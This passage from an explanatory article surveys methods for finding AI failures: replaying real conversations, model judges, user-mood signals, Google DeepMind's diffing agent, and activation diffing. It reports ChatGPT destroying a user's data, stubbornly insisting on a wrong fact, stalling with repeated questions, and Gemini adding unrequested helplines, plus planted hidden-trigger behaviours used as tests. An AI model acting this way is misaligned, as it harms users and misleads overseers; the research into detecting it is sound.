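When the judge compared pairs of real conversations, it also tended to mistake harmful ones for tests. A tester who discards every scenario that looks unrealistic might therefore throw out situations that do occur.

### What users' reactions add

Real conversations also show how people respond to a failure, which a grader of single replies doesn't see. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), model judges looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. The judges had no list of failures to look for, and a program grouped the problems they found by theme.

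One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and it wasn't clear whether that meant some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT's macro deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. Another user felt an earthquake and asked where it was centered. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, then insisted through several challenges that there had been none in the user's area. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue instead of doing the task.

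A probe generator could have written the opening request in any of these conversations. The macro looks reasonable until somebody runs it, so a judge that reads only the reply might approve it. The third problem comes from repetition, since each question is harmless by itself.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Mood is therefore useful for finding failures, but it is a poor guide to those that users like or don't notice. A user who enjoys excessive praise won't be annoyed by it. A user who is given the wrong Ethiopian date will complain only if they discover the mistake, which may happen weeks later when they miss an appointment.

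### The judge still has to notice

Real prompts cover topics that the probe generator leaves out, but they don't correct gaps in the judge model's knowledge. If a user asks about the thirteenth month of the Ethiopian calendar, a judge that grades as if the year had twelve months won't catch a wrong answer.

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 graded all 20 categories, and the targets were GPT-5 and its successors. The categories leave out honest mistakes, such as one about the calendar, no matter how many users receive them. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false.

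Sheahan compared judges of different ability on conversations that included known problems. GPT-5 detected more of the problems, with fewer false alarms, than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than the still older o1. This is encouraging because developers can search old conversations again whenever a better judge becomes available. But human experts supplied the correct labels, so the comparison can't reveal problems that both the experts and the judges missed.

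External judges also usually can't see a model's reasoning, because companies don't tend to publish it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge in the WildChat test, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for the model's conduct, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. From a confident answer alone, a judge can't easily tell that the model had doubts.

### What past conversations can't contain

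A replay can include only situations people have already been in. When a company gives a model a new tool, no old conversation includes that tool. People also stop asking for things the current model does badly, so old conversations may contain few of the requests a better model will attract. Williams and colleagues found that changes in users' messages affected their predictions less than flaws in the simulation did. They caution that this held for a series of similar models and might not hold after a big change in what a model can do.

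The simulation also stops after one reply, so it would miss a failure that develops as a user and the new model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating more of the conversation didn't noticeably improve the predictions, but those predictions were about known kinds of misbehavior.

A replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare but serious dangers. A probe generator has an advantage in testing for these dangers because it can write a thousand versions of a situation that hardly ever arises.

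Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* also argues that fixed sets of prompts can miss rare differences between two models. Its diffing agent is a language model that writes prompts, sends them to both models and compares the replies. If the replies suggest a difference, the agent can write more prompts to check. It has up to ten rounds and must report that it found nothing if it can't confirm a difference.

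Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of its own models, with a different starting prompt each time. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user brought up self-harm. The agent can ask for many stories, which helps because a single one about Elias Thorne would not look odd.

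In tests with a known answer, one copy of a model had a hidden instruction to do something odd under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent was generally better at finding the odd behavior than the condition that triggered it. One condition was a spelling mistake in the prompt, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. In the one example printed for this condition, the agent found neither the condition nor the behavior. People often misspell words, so a collection of real messages would have triggered the behavior quickly.

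Researchers had trained a small model to assume that the user is a woman, and the agent missed this behavior too. It found other differences instead, such as shorter replies with less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the trained model, because the training had changed much more than intended. That explanation is fair, but new versions of real models also differ in many harmless ways, and an agent could spend its ten rounds on those.

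Like any comparison between models, this one can't reveal a mistake both models make. The agent can also leave out subjects, as any generator can. Testers could reduce the second problem by having the agent start from real conversations and vary them, which would combine the range of subjects users raise with the agent's ability to follow up on a hint.

### Looking for changes inside the model

According to Google DeepMind, most earlier work on comparing models studied what happens inside them. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its reply. Researchers can use activations to search real prompts for new behavior without naming any behavior beforehand.

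A program runs the same real prompts through a model before and after further training, and records the activations both times. For each prompt, it subtracts the earlier activations from the later ones to get the direction and size of the change. A clustering program then groups the prompts whose activations changed in similar ways. A person or a language model reads the prompts and replies in each group and tries to work out what they have in common.

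If training had changed how the model handles dates, for example, questions about appointments, wages and birthdays might end up in the same group. A clustering program that looked only at the text would probably separate them. The method also doesn't need a judge to pick out suspicious replies, so a change could stand out even if every reply in the group looked acceptable.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have. The two versions have to be closely related, because otherwise the numbers in their lists don't correspond. A large internal change may have no effect on behavior, and a mistake that was there before the training produces no change. Whoever interprets each group can also overlook the same mistakes as a judge who reads single replies.
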